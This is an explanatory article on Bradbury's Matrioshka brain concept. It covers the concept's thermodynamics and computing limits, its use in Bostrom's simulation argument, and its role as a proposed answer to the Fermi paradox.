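# Matrioshka brains: star-powered nested computers, the simulation argument and the Fermi paradox

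## Bradbury's proposal: nested layers of computers around a star

A Matrioshka brain is a hypothetical computer that would surround a star and run on nearly all of its light. It would have many nested layers, each drawing power from the heat given off by the layer inside it. Robert J. Bradbury (1956–2011), an American computer scientist and futurist, developed the idea between 1997 and 1999 and named it after Russian nesting dolls. Philosophers and astronomers refer to it because it gives a rough estimate of how much computing a star could support and a guess at what a very old civilisation might look like through a telescope.

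### Starlight in, infrared out

Bradbury started from an argument in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, a short 1960 paper in *Science* by the physicist Freeman Dyson. Dyson reasoned that a highly developed civilisation would probably convert starlight into infrared radiation on a large scale. If its energy use keeps growing, it ends up catching most of its star's light. Whatever it does with the light, it must release the same amount of power as waste heat, and because its structures are much cooler than the star, the heat leaves as infrared. Dyson proposed that astronomers look for this glow, which they could not do in earnest until an infrared satellite flew in 1983.

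The "shells" and "layers" of a Matrioshka brain are swarms of separate objects, like a Dyson sphere, because a solid shell around a star would fail mechanically. Many readers thought Dyson meant a solid shell, a misreading that the name "Dyson sphere" encourages. The astronomer Jason Wright (2020) recounts in *Dyson Spheres* that Dyson had to correct this within the year, explaining that he meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits". Wright calculates that a solid shell ten metres thick around the Sun would buckle unless its material were about a billion times stiffer than the stiffest known. It would also drift off centre, because a star exerts no net pull on a uniform shell around it.

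A Matrioshka brain is a Type II project on the scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, which sorts civilisations by how much power they use. Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) reproduces his original figures, which come to about 4 × 10^12 watts for Type I (roughly humanity's consumption at the time), 4 × 10^26 watts for Type II (the whole output of a star like the Sun) and 4 × 10^37 watts for Type III (the output of a galaxy).

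How big such a swarm has to be depends on how cold its builders want to run it. A surface at absolute temperature T radiates power in proportion to T^4, so for a fixed power the radiator area grows as 1/T^4. Halve the temperature and you need sixteen times the area. For a closed shell around the Sun, whose surface is at 5772 kelvin (K), the radius works out as

R = R_sun × (5772 K / T)^2

where R_sun is the radius of the Sun.

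The reason for using cold computers is the Landauer limit, the minimum energy that erasing one bit must turn into heat. This minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the computer's temperature. At this limit, a machine at 30 K can erase ten times as many bits per joule as one at 300 K.

### From Jupiter brains to Matrioshka brains

The idea developed on the extropian mailing list, a 1990s internet forum for people who expected technology to extend human life and intelligence enormously. Its members already favoured another giant computer, the Jupiter brain, a single planet-sized machine kept compact so that signals could cross it quickly. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher on the list, had a version called "Zeus". In *M-Brain memories*, Bradbury (1999) quotes him describing it as a cold, planet-sized system of diamond-like material.

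Bradbury put together a discussion of Jupiter brains in about November 1997. On 6 July 1999 he told the list that the concept was obsolete. Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, announced the new name, explaining that "you need a cool name to popularize an idea", and said the concept would come up at Bioastronomy '99, a conference in Hawaii. His manuscript, *Matrioshka Brains*, is dated 21 July 1999, and he marked it as unreviewed. When a list member praised it that December, Bradbury (1999), in *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail*, replied that it was "more a collection of notes" than a formal presentation. By then he also suspected that such machines already exist elsewhere in the galaxy.

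Bradbury had three objections to the Jupiter brain, all concerning what would happen if a planet-sized machine received a star's full output. The machine would melt, because by the radiator formula an object of Jupiter's radius giving off the Sun's full power would need a surface temperature of about 18,000 K, three times the Sun's. To stay at 1000 K, it could use only about a hundred-thousandth of the Sun's output.

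A solid computer can shed heat only at its surface, so coolant has to carry the heat out from the middle, and friction grows with the distance. Bradbury estimated that even a one-cubic-centimetre computer with moving parts of molecular size would use tens of percent of its power to circulate coolant, and a planet-sized one more than 99.999 percent. He took his numbers from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose 1992 book *Nanosystems* describes such computers.

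Bradbury objected to building many small Jupiter brains and spreading them around the star, because each one would warm its neighbours on every side. Past some point, the drawbacks of the shielding and extra cooling would outweigh the benefit of short signal paths.

Bradbury acknowledged that a planet-sized computer could still run on modest power. He thought a group of cold planetoids, each using little energy, was a reasonable design for problems that need a lot of communication and less raw processing.

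### How the layers work

Each element of the innermost swarm has a collector on its sunward side that turns part of the light it catches into power for processors and memory. Coolant carries their heat to a radiator on the far side, which emits it outward to the collectors of the next swarm. That swarm does the same at a lower temperature, and the process repeats in each swarm farther out.

Each layer must be colder than the one inside it. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, point out that waste heat from a structure cannot directly power computation in a system at the same temperature; only something colder can get work out of it. The total power stays the same from layer to layer, because in a steady state each layer passes on as much energy as it receives. As Lacki (2016) describes in *Type III Societies (Apparently)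 Do Not Exist*, the sequence can continue until the outermost swarm is nearly as cold as the cosmic microwave background, the 2.7 K radiation that fills space.

Bradbury expected nested layers to use 80 to 90 percent of the star's energy, compared with about 30 percent for a single layer. Wright (2023) later found that nesting has little or no advantage for computation, in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*.

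Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected on the list in December 1999 that the design was thermodynamically wasteful, since every computing element would heat the others. Bradbury replied in *Reversible computing & MBrains* (1999) that his layers radiate only away from the star, so each layer's waste heat powers the next. This resolves the problem for the radiators but not for the collectors, because a warm surface that absorbs heat from inside also radiates some back, making the inner layers hotter than the simple formula predicts. In his 2023 analysis, Wright eliminated this loss by assuming optical circulators, devices that let light in by one path and send it out by another.

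Dai's second suggestion was to compute with reversible machines in one cold place and send the unwanted bits to be erased at the edge of the civilisation or around black holes. In principle, a computer has to produce heat only when it erases information. A reversible computer keeps enough of its history to run backwards, so it can avoid most erasure and get below the Landauer limit. Bradbury liked the idea of using black holes but doubted the rest. He said reversible machines need extra circuits to store the intermediate states and extra time to undo the calculation.

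Temperature also determines what each layer is made of. Bradbury wanted every layer as close to the star as possible without being destroyed, to keep signal paths short, and he listed candidate materials: titanium carbide, aluminium oxide, diamond, silicon carbide, gallium arsenide, silicon, organic compounds and high-temperature superconductors. The heat-resistant ceramics would go in the inner layers, and superconducting logic would go in some of the outermost layers, where it is colder than liquid nitrogen (77 K). The supply of elements also limits the choice, and he suspected that gallium arsenide would run short.

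Years later he filled in more of the plan in comments on Wikipedia's *Talk:Matrioshka brain*. He put the number of layers at "probably 5-10", in orbits from inside Mercury's to outside Pluto's. The inner layers would do most of the computing and the outer ones would hold most of the storage. Iron might serve as liquid coolant in the hottest layers and as a storage medium in the coldest. Radiators and cooling fluid would make up most of the mass, and processors only a small part. He was replying to a reader named Chris, who had complained that the outer layers hold most of the mass and do little of the computing, and he seems to concede the point more than rebut it.

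Bradbury planned for layers to communicate mostly inward, over the shorter paths, while heat went outward, but a machine as wide as the solar system would still be slow as a whole. He accepted this, since a compact machine would do better only on a limited set of problems that need a quick answer, and the layered one would do better on the very largest. Asked whether a bigger brain thinks more slowly, Bradbury agreed that "getting larger has diminishing returns on investment".

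Construction would begin with the asteroids and small planets, which are the easiest to take apart, and move on to the large planets. Once the first collectors worked, the Sun would supply enough energy for the job. Wright estimates that it puts out enough in under a thousand years to pull Jupiter apart atom by atom and throw it out of the solar system. The builders would sort the material as they went, sending carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and aluminium inward and some of the heavier metals outward. The machine would start small and hot, then grow larger and colder as its owners added outer layers for long-term storage.

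### How large the layers have to be

Bradbury's layout can be tested with the radius formula. The table gives the radius of a closed layer around today's Sun in astronomical units (au, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and the time light takes to cross from one side to the other. The last column scales up a figure from Wright's 2023 paper of roughly one Earth mass for a layer one centimetre thick at 1 au.

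| Temperature | Radius | Position in the solar system | Light-crossing time | Mass at 1 cm thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 K | 0.15 au | well inside Mercury's orbit | 2.6 minutes | 0.02 Earths |
| 300 K | 1.7 au | just beyond Mars | 29 minutes | 3 Earths |
| 100 K | 15 au | between Saturn and Uranus | 4.3 hours | 240 Earths |
| 30 K | 170 au | over four times as far out as Pluto | 2 days | 30,000 Earths |

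The inner rows are consistent with Bradbury's proposal. His remark that superconducting layers would need radiators beyond the outer planets also fits, since 77 K corresponds to 26 au, a little short of Neptune. The coldest layer is the problem. The planets total about 450 Earth masses, most of it hydrogen and helium. Spread over a sphere of 170 au radius, all of that would make a film about 0.15 millimetres thick, with nothing left for the other layers.

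Bradbury's manuscript describes a final stage with a radius of about 5 au and a temperature below 30 K. This is impossible around the present Sun, because a layer at 5 au has to run at about 176 K to get rid of the Sun's heat. Folding the radiators to gain area does not help, because the folds radiate heat onto one another. A layer at 5 au could run at 30 K only if the star were dimmed by a factor of (176/30)^4, or a little over a thousand.

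He had a way to dim the star, called "star lifting", which means removing matter from it so that it burns more slowly. But the version he gave on Wikipedia's discussion page would not remove nearly enough. He proposed to keep the heavier elements for construction and probably return the hydrogen and helium to the Sun, and the heavier elements make up less than 2 percent of its mass. A star with a thousandth of the Sun's output has about a tenth of its mass, so the builders would have to permanently remove about nine-tenths of the Sun. Wright notes that the Sun needs about 30 million years to produce enough energy to unbind itself completely. Lifting most of it would take a comparable time even if the builders used all of its output. The final stage is therefore physically consistent, but reaching it would take a very long time, and the resulting machine would have only a thousandth of the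 power for computing.

### Where the figure of 10^42 comes from

Bradbury's best-known figure is 10^42 operations per second. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom credits him with this rough estimate for a computer with about the mass of a large planet. The estimate can be reconstructed in two steps.

The Sun emits about 4 × 10^26 watts. Drexler's one-cubic-centimetre nanocomputer uses 10^5 watts and performs 10^21 instructions per second. The Sun could therefore power 4 × 10^21 of them, which together would perform 4 × 10^42 instructions per second, or about 10^42.

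A capacity of 10^42 operations per second is roughly consistent with the July 1999 announcement, in which Bradbury gave the machine between 1,000 and 10,000 trillion times the thinking capacity of the whole human population. One of the estimates Bostrom cites for the human brain is 10^16 to 10^17 operations per second, or 6 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26 for six billion people. Dividing 10^42 by that total gives about 1,700 to 17,000 trillion.

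The calculation includes the star's power only once, so nesting the layers doesn't raise the figure. A single layer of Drexler's machines with enough radiators would reach it too. Packed together, the processors' 4 × 10^21 cubic centimetres would make a ball about 200 kilometres across, the size of a large asteroid. If the whole machine weighs as much as a large planet, nearly all of that mass is cooling and support.

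Bradbury's estimate depends heavily on Drexler's nanocomputer, which exists only as a design. An estimate based on real hardware is much lower. In *Matrioshka Brain*, a short paper from the University of Leicester, Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017) estimated that layers of solar panels around a star could support 9 × 10^18 times the computing power of China's Sunway TaihuLight, then the fastest supercomputer. TaihuLight peaked at about 1.25 × 10^17 calculations per second, so the total is about 10^36. This is a million times less than Bradbury's figure for the same kind of star, and nearly all of the gap comes from the difference in calculations per watt between TaihuLight and Drexler's design.

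Bradbury thought Drexler's computer could soon be built. He expected nanoassembly, the construction of objects atom by atom with molecular tools, to arrive between 2010 and 2015. It did not, and no laboratory has built the computer. Chemists have made single molecular motors and switches, for which three of them shared the 2016 Nobel Prize, but these are still far from a molecular factory. The technology for collecting a star's light is no further along. By 2023, according to Wright, humanity had put about 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into Earth orbit, enough to intercept roughly one part in 10^19 of the Sun's light.

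## How much it could compute, and Bostrom's use of the figure

Bradbury's figure of 10^42 operations per second assumes a particular machine design. Thermodynamics sets a more general limit that applies to any hardware that erases bits.

### The thermodynamic ceiling

In 2023 Wright derived the largest number of bits per second that a shell at temperature T can erase around a star of luminosity L and surface temperature T_star:

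r = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T_star)

The middle factor divides the star's power by the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. The last factor is the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of heat from a source at T_star that an engine can turn into work while discarding waste heat at T. For a 300 K shell around the Sun, this efficiency is about 0.95.

The factor of 4/3 is consistent with the Landauer limit. Erasing a bit requires removing a fixed amount of entropy, k ln 2, and thermal radiation carries away a third more entropy per joule than heat conducted at the same temperature.

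For the Sun, the formula gives about 1.7 × 10^47 erasures per second at 300 K and about ten times as many at 30 K. The colder shell needs ten thousand times the radiator area, and therefore roughly ten thousand times the mass. Wright finds that doubling the mass of a large shell raises its computing rate by only about 20 percent. A real swarm would do somewhat worse than a closed shell, because its members shade one another and some light escapes through the gaps.

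The ceiling is about 40,000 times higher than the 4 × 10^42 instructions per second that Drexler's nanocomputers would perform using the Sun's output. Not all of that gap is room for improvement, because the ceiling counts erasures and one instruction can involve many of them. An instruction such as adding two long numbers passes through many logic gates, and in an ordinary computer most of them discard information. Drexler's design uses 10^-16 joules per instruction, which is the minimum energy for about 35,000 erasures at 300 K. If a typical instruction involved a thousand erasures, the design would use about 35 times the minimum energy.

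### When nesting helps

Wright's formula also implies that the inner layers of a Matrioshka brain add nothing to its total computing rate. For a shell at 1000 K inside a shell at 300 K, the inner shell's rate is 1/1000 − 1/T_star, apart from the common factor of (4/3)L/(k ln 2). The outer shell receives the same power, but at 1000 K instead of the star's temperature, so its rate is 1/300 − 1/1000. When the two rates are added, the 1/1000 terms cancel, leaving 1/300 − 1/T_star, the rate the outer shell would have alone.

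The inner shell performs 4.4 × 10^46 erasures per second and the outer one 12.4 × 10^46, for a total of 1.7 × 10^47. The inner shell only moves some of the work closer to the star, so a single shell is better if running each one carries any overhead, such as steering.

That result assumes perfect engines. Wright also considered engines with an efficiency of 1 − √(T/T_star), which lose some work because heat takes time to flow through them. With these engines, the pair of shells performs about 19 percent fewer erasures than the 300 K shell alone, because the energy passes through two lossy engines instead of one.

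An exception that matters for Bradbury arises if each operation uses far more energy than the Landauer minimum, and the same amount at every temperature. Cooling then saves no energy per operation, so the builders want as much usable work as possible. A computer turns all the work it receives back into heat, so a colder layer can extract work from the same energy again. Wright calculates that five shells, at 1000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K, would together supply internal work equal to 3.56 times the star's output. An infinite number of shells between 1000 K and 10 K would supply about 5.4 times the output.

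Drexler's machine easily meets the first condition, since each instruction uses tens of thousands of times the energy of one erasure. It is unclear whether it meets the second. Bradbury expected each layer to use different hardware, and nobody has worked out how much energy an instruction would use in each one.

If the energy per instruction did stay constant, five layers would raise the total from 4 × 10^42 to about 1.4 × 10^43 instructions per second. But the 10 K shell would have a radius of about 1,500 au and, at one centimetre thick, about seven times the Sun's mass. Stopping at 100 K leaves three shells, which together could use 2.2 times the star's output. Nesting therefore multiplies the computation by two or three if the computers are fairly inefficient, but there is less reason to nest the closer they come to the Landauer limit.

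Bradbury's claim that nested layers would use 80 to 90 percent of the starlight, against 30 percent for one layer, therefore reflects the quality of the engines more than any physical law. Wright gives 95 percent for a single ideal shell at about 1 au, and the lossy engines would still reach 77 percent at 300 K. Bradbury may have been thinking of something like ordinary solar cells. If each layer converted 30 percent of the light left by the one before, five or six layers would together convert 83 to 88 percent, within his range.

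### Reversible computing

All of these limits apply to erasing bits, so a machine that erases fewer bits can compute more. A reversible computer copies out its answer before it runs backwards, and it uses the Landauer energy only when it eventually discards an answer or corrects an error. Drexler's mechanical logic was a reversible design, as Bradbury told the extropian list.

Reversible computing would remove the fixed limit on operations per joule, but the machine would still need radiators. Wright notes that errors would still build up at some rate, and that correcting each one produces entropy the machine must get rid of.

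Reversible computers also lose energy to friction. In many designs the loss per operation is proportional to speed, so a builder with fixed power can compute more by running more hardware more slowly. Four times the hardware, each piece at half speed, does twice the work for the same power. The supply of matter and the time the owner is willing to wait for results would limit such a machine as much as the star's light would.

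### What an ancestor-simulation would cost

Bostrom used Bradbury's figure to argue that an advanced civilisation could simulate human history many times over. He wanted a lower bound on such a civilisation's computing power, based only on mechanisms that physicists understand. He therefore set aside a much larger figure from the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that one kilogram of matter could perform at most 5 × 10^50 logical operations per second.

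Bostrom describes Bradbury's computer only by its planetary mass, but performing 10^42 instructions per second would require about a quarter of the Sun's output. A Jupiter-sized machine no hotter than 1000 K could perform only about 4 × 10^37 instructions per second. Bostrom adds that a civilisation might build an astronomical number of these computers. Each would need a large share of a star's light.

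He then estimates how much computing a human mind takes. The roboticist Hans Moravec measured how much computing it takes to reproduce the contrast-enhancing part of the retina, which scientists understand well, and scaled it up to about 10^14 operations per second for the whole brain. An estimate based on the number of synapses and how often they fire gives 10^16 to 10^17 operations per second. Bostrom says that simulating the inner workings of each synapse could take more, but he expects the brain to contain a lot of redundancy that reliable hardware could do without. Simulating the senses adds almost nothing, since they deliver at most about 10^8 bits per second.

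An ancestor-simulation, his term for a simulation of the whole mental history of humankind, then costs

10^11 people × 50 years × 3 × 10^7 seconds per year × 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second

which comes to between 1.5 × 10^34 and 1.5 × 10^37 operations. Bostrom's own totals are lower. The May 2001 draft of *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* enters a year as 3 million seconds instead of 30 million and arrives at 10^32 to 10^35. The version published in 2003 corrects the length of the year and gives 10^33 to 10^36, still about fifteen times less than its own factors multiply to.

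The slip makes no difference to his argument, as the running times on three very different machines show.

| Machine | Operations per second | Time at 10^14 per brain | Time at 10^17 per brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrioshka brain, Drexler's hardware | 10^42 | 0.015 microseconds | 15 microseconds |
| Jupiter-sized computer at 1000 K, Drexler's hardware | 4 × 10^37 | 0.4 milliseconds | 0.4 seconds |
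| Matrioshka brain as efficient as TaihuLight | 10^36 | 15 milliseconds | 15 seconds |

An extreme estimate of the brain's computation can be drawn from its power use of about 20 watts, which at the Landauer limit and body temperature would allow some 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. This is a loose ceiling, because Landauer's original formula covers only a simple case, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), notes of an interview with a Santa Fe Institute researcher. Even if the simulators used a full instruction for each erasure, Bradbury's machine would take about one second to simulate all of human history.

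### The three-way conclusion

Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost every civilisation at our stage fails to reach a "posthuman" stage, at which it has most of the technology physics allows; almost no posthuman civilisation runs a significant number of ancestor-simulations; or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The reasoning is a matter of counting people. Let p be the fraction of civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, f the fraction of those that take an interest in ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilisation runs. For every real history there are then p × f × N simulated ones. If each contains about as many people as a real history, the simulated share of all people is

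pfN / (pfN + 1)

Bostrom assumes that a simulated mind would be conscious and that its experiences would be indistinguishable from ours. If so, he says, the probability you assign to being simulated should equal that share. When N is enormous, the share is close to 1 unless p or f is close to zero.

Computing power affects the argument only through N. Suppose each interested civilisation runs ancestor-simulations on one machine for a year, using the higher estimate of the computing a brain requires. N is then about 2 × 10^12 with Drexler's hardware and about 2 million with TaihuLight's efficiency. If one civilisation in a thousand gets that far and takes an interest, 99.95 percent of all people would be simulated even with the weaker machine. Bradbury's figure would have to be a trillion times too high before a machine could simulate only one history in a year. The assumptions about consciousness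 and the values of p and f are therefore better grounds for rejecting the third possibility than the estimates of computing power.

For f to be near zero, nearly all posthuman civilisations would have to develop in the same direction. Bostrom considers an ethical ban on simulations because of the suffering of the people inside them, but points out that a moral consensus would not be enough without a way to enforce it on everyone. Posthumans might also lose interest if they already know what a simulation could teach them and have more efficient ways to enjoy themselves. Spider's Web's *Czy żyjemy w symulacji?* (2026) summarises an interview with the astronomer Catherine Heymans, who published *How to Design a Universe* in September 2026. She suggests that the simulators may be trying to understand consciousness, which would give them a reason to stay interested.

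Bostrom recommends dividing one's belief roughly evenly between the three possibilities. He adds that if we ever began running ancestor-simulations, we would have strong evidence against the first two.

Capacity matters more for simulations inside simulations. If simulated people build their own Matrioshka brain, the host computer must also carry out all of that brain's operations, and running it at full speed would use the entire capacity of a host the same size. Bostrom thinks this may take too much computing power, in which case simulators would probably switch a simulation off as its inhabitants approached the posthuman stage.

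### How much of the world to simulate

These estimates cover the computation needed to simulate minds and almost nothing else. Bostrom assumes that the simulators can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant galaxies in highly compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looks. They would have to simulate our computers down to individual logic elements, but he thinks this would take little computing power by their standards. If someone noticed an anomaly, the simulators could edit that person's memory or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation.

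The astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculated how much energy a simulation would need if it included the physics. He considered simulations of the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, and a low-resolution Earth that still agrees with observations of high-energy neutrinos, and judged all three impossible or nearly so.

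A rough calculation shows how much energy a fully detailed simulation of the Earth would need. The Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a region of given size and energy can hold, allows the Earth about 10^75 bits. The simulators would have to overwrite these bits for each new moment. Doing so once at 2.7 K would take about 2.5 × 10^52 joules, which the Sun would need about 2 × 10^18 years to supply.

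For the low-resolution Earth, Vazza used neutrinos that cross the planet before reaching IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. A simulation has to be fine-grained enough to model their passage correctly. According to *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a blog reply to Vazza, simulating one second of history would still take geological ages on a black hole, the most powerful computer that physics permits.

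As that title suggests, Vazza calculates the requirements for a kind of simulation that Bostrom never proposed. Bostrom had called simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level "obviously infeasible". The neutrino case comes closer to his argument, but it assumes that the simulators track each particle through the rock. In Bostrom's scheme they need only produce plausible detector readings, and the computation required depends on how many records scientists examine and how closely they cross-check them. Vazza's result therefore does little to rule out a simulation that computes only what people observe, though it is strong evidence against one that computes physics everywhere.

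Lincoln Cannon also replied to Vazza, in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation* (2025). He praised the scope of the analysis but thought it overstated the constraints.

Another way around Vazza's limits is to suppose that the simulators live in a universe with different physics. Bostrom allows for this, and Vazza's title restricts his claim to "this Universe". But Bostrom expects many simulations because civilisations like ours could build the computers, and he supports this with Bradbury's and Drexler's figures, which assume our physics. Simulators in a universe with different physics might have unlimited power, but those figures are not evidence that such simulators exist.

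Robohub's *Relax, we're not living in a computer simulation* raises a different objection, conjecturing that a non-trivial simulation of a complex system, such as a human being, always takes more energy than the real thing uses. The headline of *Инструкция по сборке Вселенной*, a user's post from October 2026 on the Russian technology site iXBT Live, puts the energy needed to simulate a person far lower, at no more than a desk lamp uses.

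Both can be right, because the energy a mind needs depends on the hardware. At 10^17 operations per second, a mind would need about 10 watts on Drexler's nanocomputer, half of what a brain uses. On TaihuLight, which draws about 15 megawatts, the same mind would need about 12 megawatts. Better software could also reduce the energy needed. Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) argues that an artificial mind designed from scratch might need energy only for its higher-level representations, and not for billions of separate neural firings.

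Simulating the minds of all eight billion people now alive, at 10 watts each, would take about 80 gigawatts, a few percent of the electricity the world generates. If Drexler's computer can be built, Bostrom's simulators could run their simulations without a Matrioshka brain.

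## Matrioshka brains as an answer to the Fermi paradox

Bradbury also used Matrioshka brains to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so travellers at one percent of the speed of light could cross it in ten million years. Even with long stops at each star, they would need far less time than the galaxy has existed. *Eternal Monuments Among the Stars* (Centauri Dreams, 2012) reports the astronomer Charles Lineweaver's estimate that Earth-like planets are on average 1.8 billion years older than ours. Other civilisations should therefore have had time to reach us or to build something we could see.

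### Bradbury's 1999 argument

In his July 1999 manuscript, Bradbury's answer to Fermi's question was "Almost everywhere we look". His argument has five premises:

1. A civilisation leaks radio signals for only a few centuries.
2. It then turns its planetary system into a Matrioshka brain.
3. Signals between stars take so long that further growth and colonies are poor investments.
4. A mind of that size has no reason to signal to us.
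5. Old brains radiate just above the 2.7 K cosmic background, which makes them hard to see.

The first premise explains radio silence fairly well. Suppose a million civilisations have arisen at random times over the past ten billion years, and each leaked radio signals for 300 years. On average, only 0.03 of them would be leaking at any moment, so we would expect to hear nothing even in a crowded galaxy.

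The fifth is much harder to satisfy. A closed layer at 3 K around the present Sun would need a radius of about 30,000 au, or half a light year, partly because it would absorb two-thirds as much heat from the background as it gave off. If it were one centimetre thick, it would weigh nearly 3,000 times as much as the Sun. Only a machine using a tiny fraction of the Sun's power could realistically run that cold, and running cold does not by itself reduce the total power a machine gives off.

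### The dark matter claim

Bradbury thought astronomers might already have detected Matrioshka brains. In the 1990s the MACHO project watched stars in the Magellanic Clouds, two small neighbouring galaxies, for microlensing, the temporary brightening of a star when the gravity of a compact object passing in front of it focuses its light. APS News' *MACHO Project Makes First Detection of Dark Matter in Milky Way* (1995) reported that such objects could account for about 19 percent of the dark matter in our galaxy's halo, the roughly spherical region around its disc. Bradbury was looking for dark objects of this kind, with the mass of a small star.

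Bradbury went on to suggest that Matrioshka brains could explain dark matter more generally. In January 2000, reacting to news of how massive galaxy haloes are, he said the choice was between "Lots and lots and lots of MBrains" and a strange universe containing "magic matter". He also cited a shortage of visible stars in the halo and the low metal content of globular clusters, the dense balls of old stars that orbit the galaxy.

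Bradbury was less sure of this than the slogan suggests. In August 1999 Sandberg asked whether newly detected hydrogen gas was bad news for the idea or only showed that the brains were "sloppy eaters", and Bradbury said he still had to read the papers. In July 2000 he wrote that he usually granted the need for dark matter not made of atoms, but suspected that astronomers might have to re-examine that need if he was right about advanced civilisations.

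The cosmic microwave background rules out Matrioshka brains as the bulk of dark matter. Its light dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. Before then, ordinary matter and light moved together as one fluid that oscillated in and out of denser regions, while dark matter did not interact with the light. The pattern of hot and cold spots therefore depends on the amounts of ordinary and dark matter, and the Planck satellite's measurements put ordinary matter at about a sixth of all matter. Matrioshka brains are made of ordinary matter, and none could have been built before that light was released, so any matter now in them is part of that sixth.

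The microlensing evidence also weakened. *The OGLE View of Microlensing towards the Magellanic Clouds* (2010), from a Polish survey, found that objects of 0.4 solar masses make up at most 6 or 7 percent of the halo. It also ruled out one of MACHO's events as microlensing, because the star brightened again several times, which a passing lens would not cause. *Search for Black Holes in the Galactic Halo by Gravitational Microlensing* (2022) combined MACHO's data with another survey's and found that objects of up to a thousand solar masses do not make up a major part of the halo.

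*A new look at microlensing limits on dark matter* (2015) pointed out that the limits depend on a model of the halo, and argued for reconsidering compact objects as dark matter because nobody had found a convincing dark matter particle. But *No massive black holes in the Milky Way halo* (2024), based on twenty years of OGLE observations, found that the choice of halo model makes little difference. It limits objects between roughly 0.0002 and 6 solar masses to about 1 percent of dark matter, and that range includes nearly every star one might build a Matrioshka brain around. *Microlensing optical depth, event rate, and limits on compact objects* (2025) also found that the halo model adds less uncertainty than older models implied.

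These limits apply less well to Matrioshka brains than to black holes. A lens of half the Sun's mass about 33,000 light years away would focus a background star's light into a ring about 6 au in radius. Bradbury's 5 au final stage would fit inside that ring. But a 100 K layer around a Sun-like star would have a radius of 15 au and would block the background star for months, so a search for brightening stars would miss it. The limit from the cosmic microwave background applies to machines of any size.

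The other two clues have ordinary explanations. Globular clusters formed before earlier stars had made many heavy elements, so mining isn't needed to explain why they contain so few. If most of the halo's mass was never in stars, the shortage of halo stars can also be explained without Matrioshka brains.

None of this rules out rarer Matrioshka brains, because microlensing surveys set only an upper limit on their abundance. Neutron stars exist, yet *No massive black holes in the Milky Way halo* cites an estimate that they make up less than 0.01 percent of the halo's mass, far below what the survey could exclude. One percent of a halo of a trillion solar masses would be enough for ten billion brains of one solar mass each. But Bradbury lost his positive evidence, which was the main reason to say "almost everywhere".

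### Moving to the edge of the galaxy

In 2006 Bradbury and the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković published a version that does not depend on dark matter, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.) They argue that advanced civilisations move outward through the galaxy because computing is more efficient farther out. They start from the historian Steven Dick's "Intelligence Principle", which holds that the drive to maintain and improve intelligence dominates cultural evolution. If civilisations care most about processing information, the Landauer limit gives them a reason to seek cold surroundings.

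Starlight warms any solid body in interstellar space, and there is less of it farther from the galactic centre. In the outermost regions, the temperature of such a body falls as 1/√R, where R is its distance from the centre. The computation it can do per joule therefore grows as √R, until the cosmic background radiation keeps it from cooling further. Supernovae and other violent events are also rarer there. Giant gas clouds are cold inside too, at about 10 K, but they last only about a million years. The supply of matter limits how far out a civilisation would go.

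Ćirković and Bradbury argue that the scarcity of heavy elements in the outer galaxy need not be a drawback for an advanced civilisation building there. They say stars make those elements very wastefully, so such a civilisation would prefer to fuse untouched hydrogen under its own control.

They also explain in more detail why no other civilisation has contacted us. A distant civilisation sees the Earth as it was before we had technology, and would waste resources by signalling to every planet with life. It might also prefer to leave us alone. Bradbury thought that no civilisation could prove its computers were the best possible design, so a younger one might find a better design by "dumb luck" if nobody interfered.

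The argument's weak point is that the move gains little. By their own figures, starlight near the Sun has a little under twice the energy density of the cosmic background, so a large black body here would settle at about 3.5 K. Garrett (2026) puts the temperature at 3.5 to 4 K in *Slysh haloes*. Moving out to 2.7 K would therefore raise computation per joule by only 30 to 50 percent. Moving from 1 au to 100 au within our own solar system would raise it tenfold, by cooling a passive body from 278 K to 28 K. A Matrioshka brain with an outer layer at 30 K also gets nearly all its heat from its own star, so its surroundings hardly matter. The argument works best for civilisations that have already stopped relying on a star for energy.

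If we should expect radio silence, it makes sense to look for something else. Bradbury, Ćirković and Dvorsky (2011), in *Dysonian Approach to SETI*, propose searching for large-scale engineering alongside the usual searches for deliberate signals. Ćirković had already suggested the name "Dysonian" in 2006. Centauri Dreams' *Rethinking SETI's Targets* (2012) explains the "middle ground" in the 2011 paper's subtitle as a position between traditional radio searches and critics who think SETI is a waste of money.

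A practical advantage of this approach is that a structure can outlast its builders, so we do not have to observe them during the brief period when they use radio. Besides waste heat, the 2011 paper lists as possible signs gamma rays from burning antimatter, large artificial objects crossing in front of stars, and odd chemicals in stellar spectra. It recommends looking for Dyson spheres at about 50 K as well as the usual 300 K, because computers do not need temperatures comfortable for living things.

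### Waiting for a colder universe

A civilisation could wait instead of moving somewhere colder. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that advanced civilisations are aestivating, as some animals do when they sleep through a hot summer. On this view, they expanded early, secured their resources, and then shut down nearly all activity until the universe cools.

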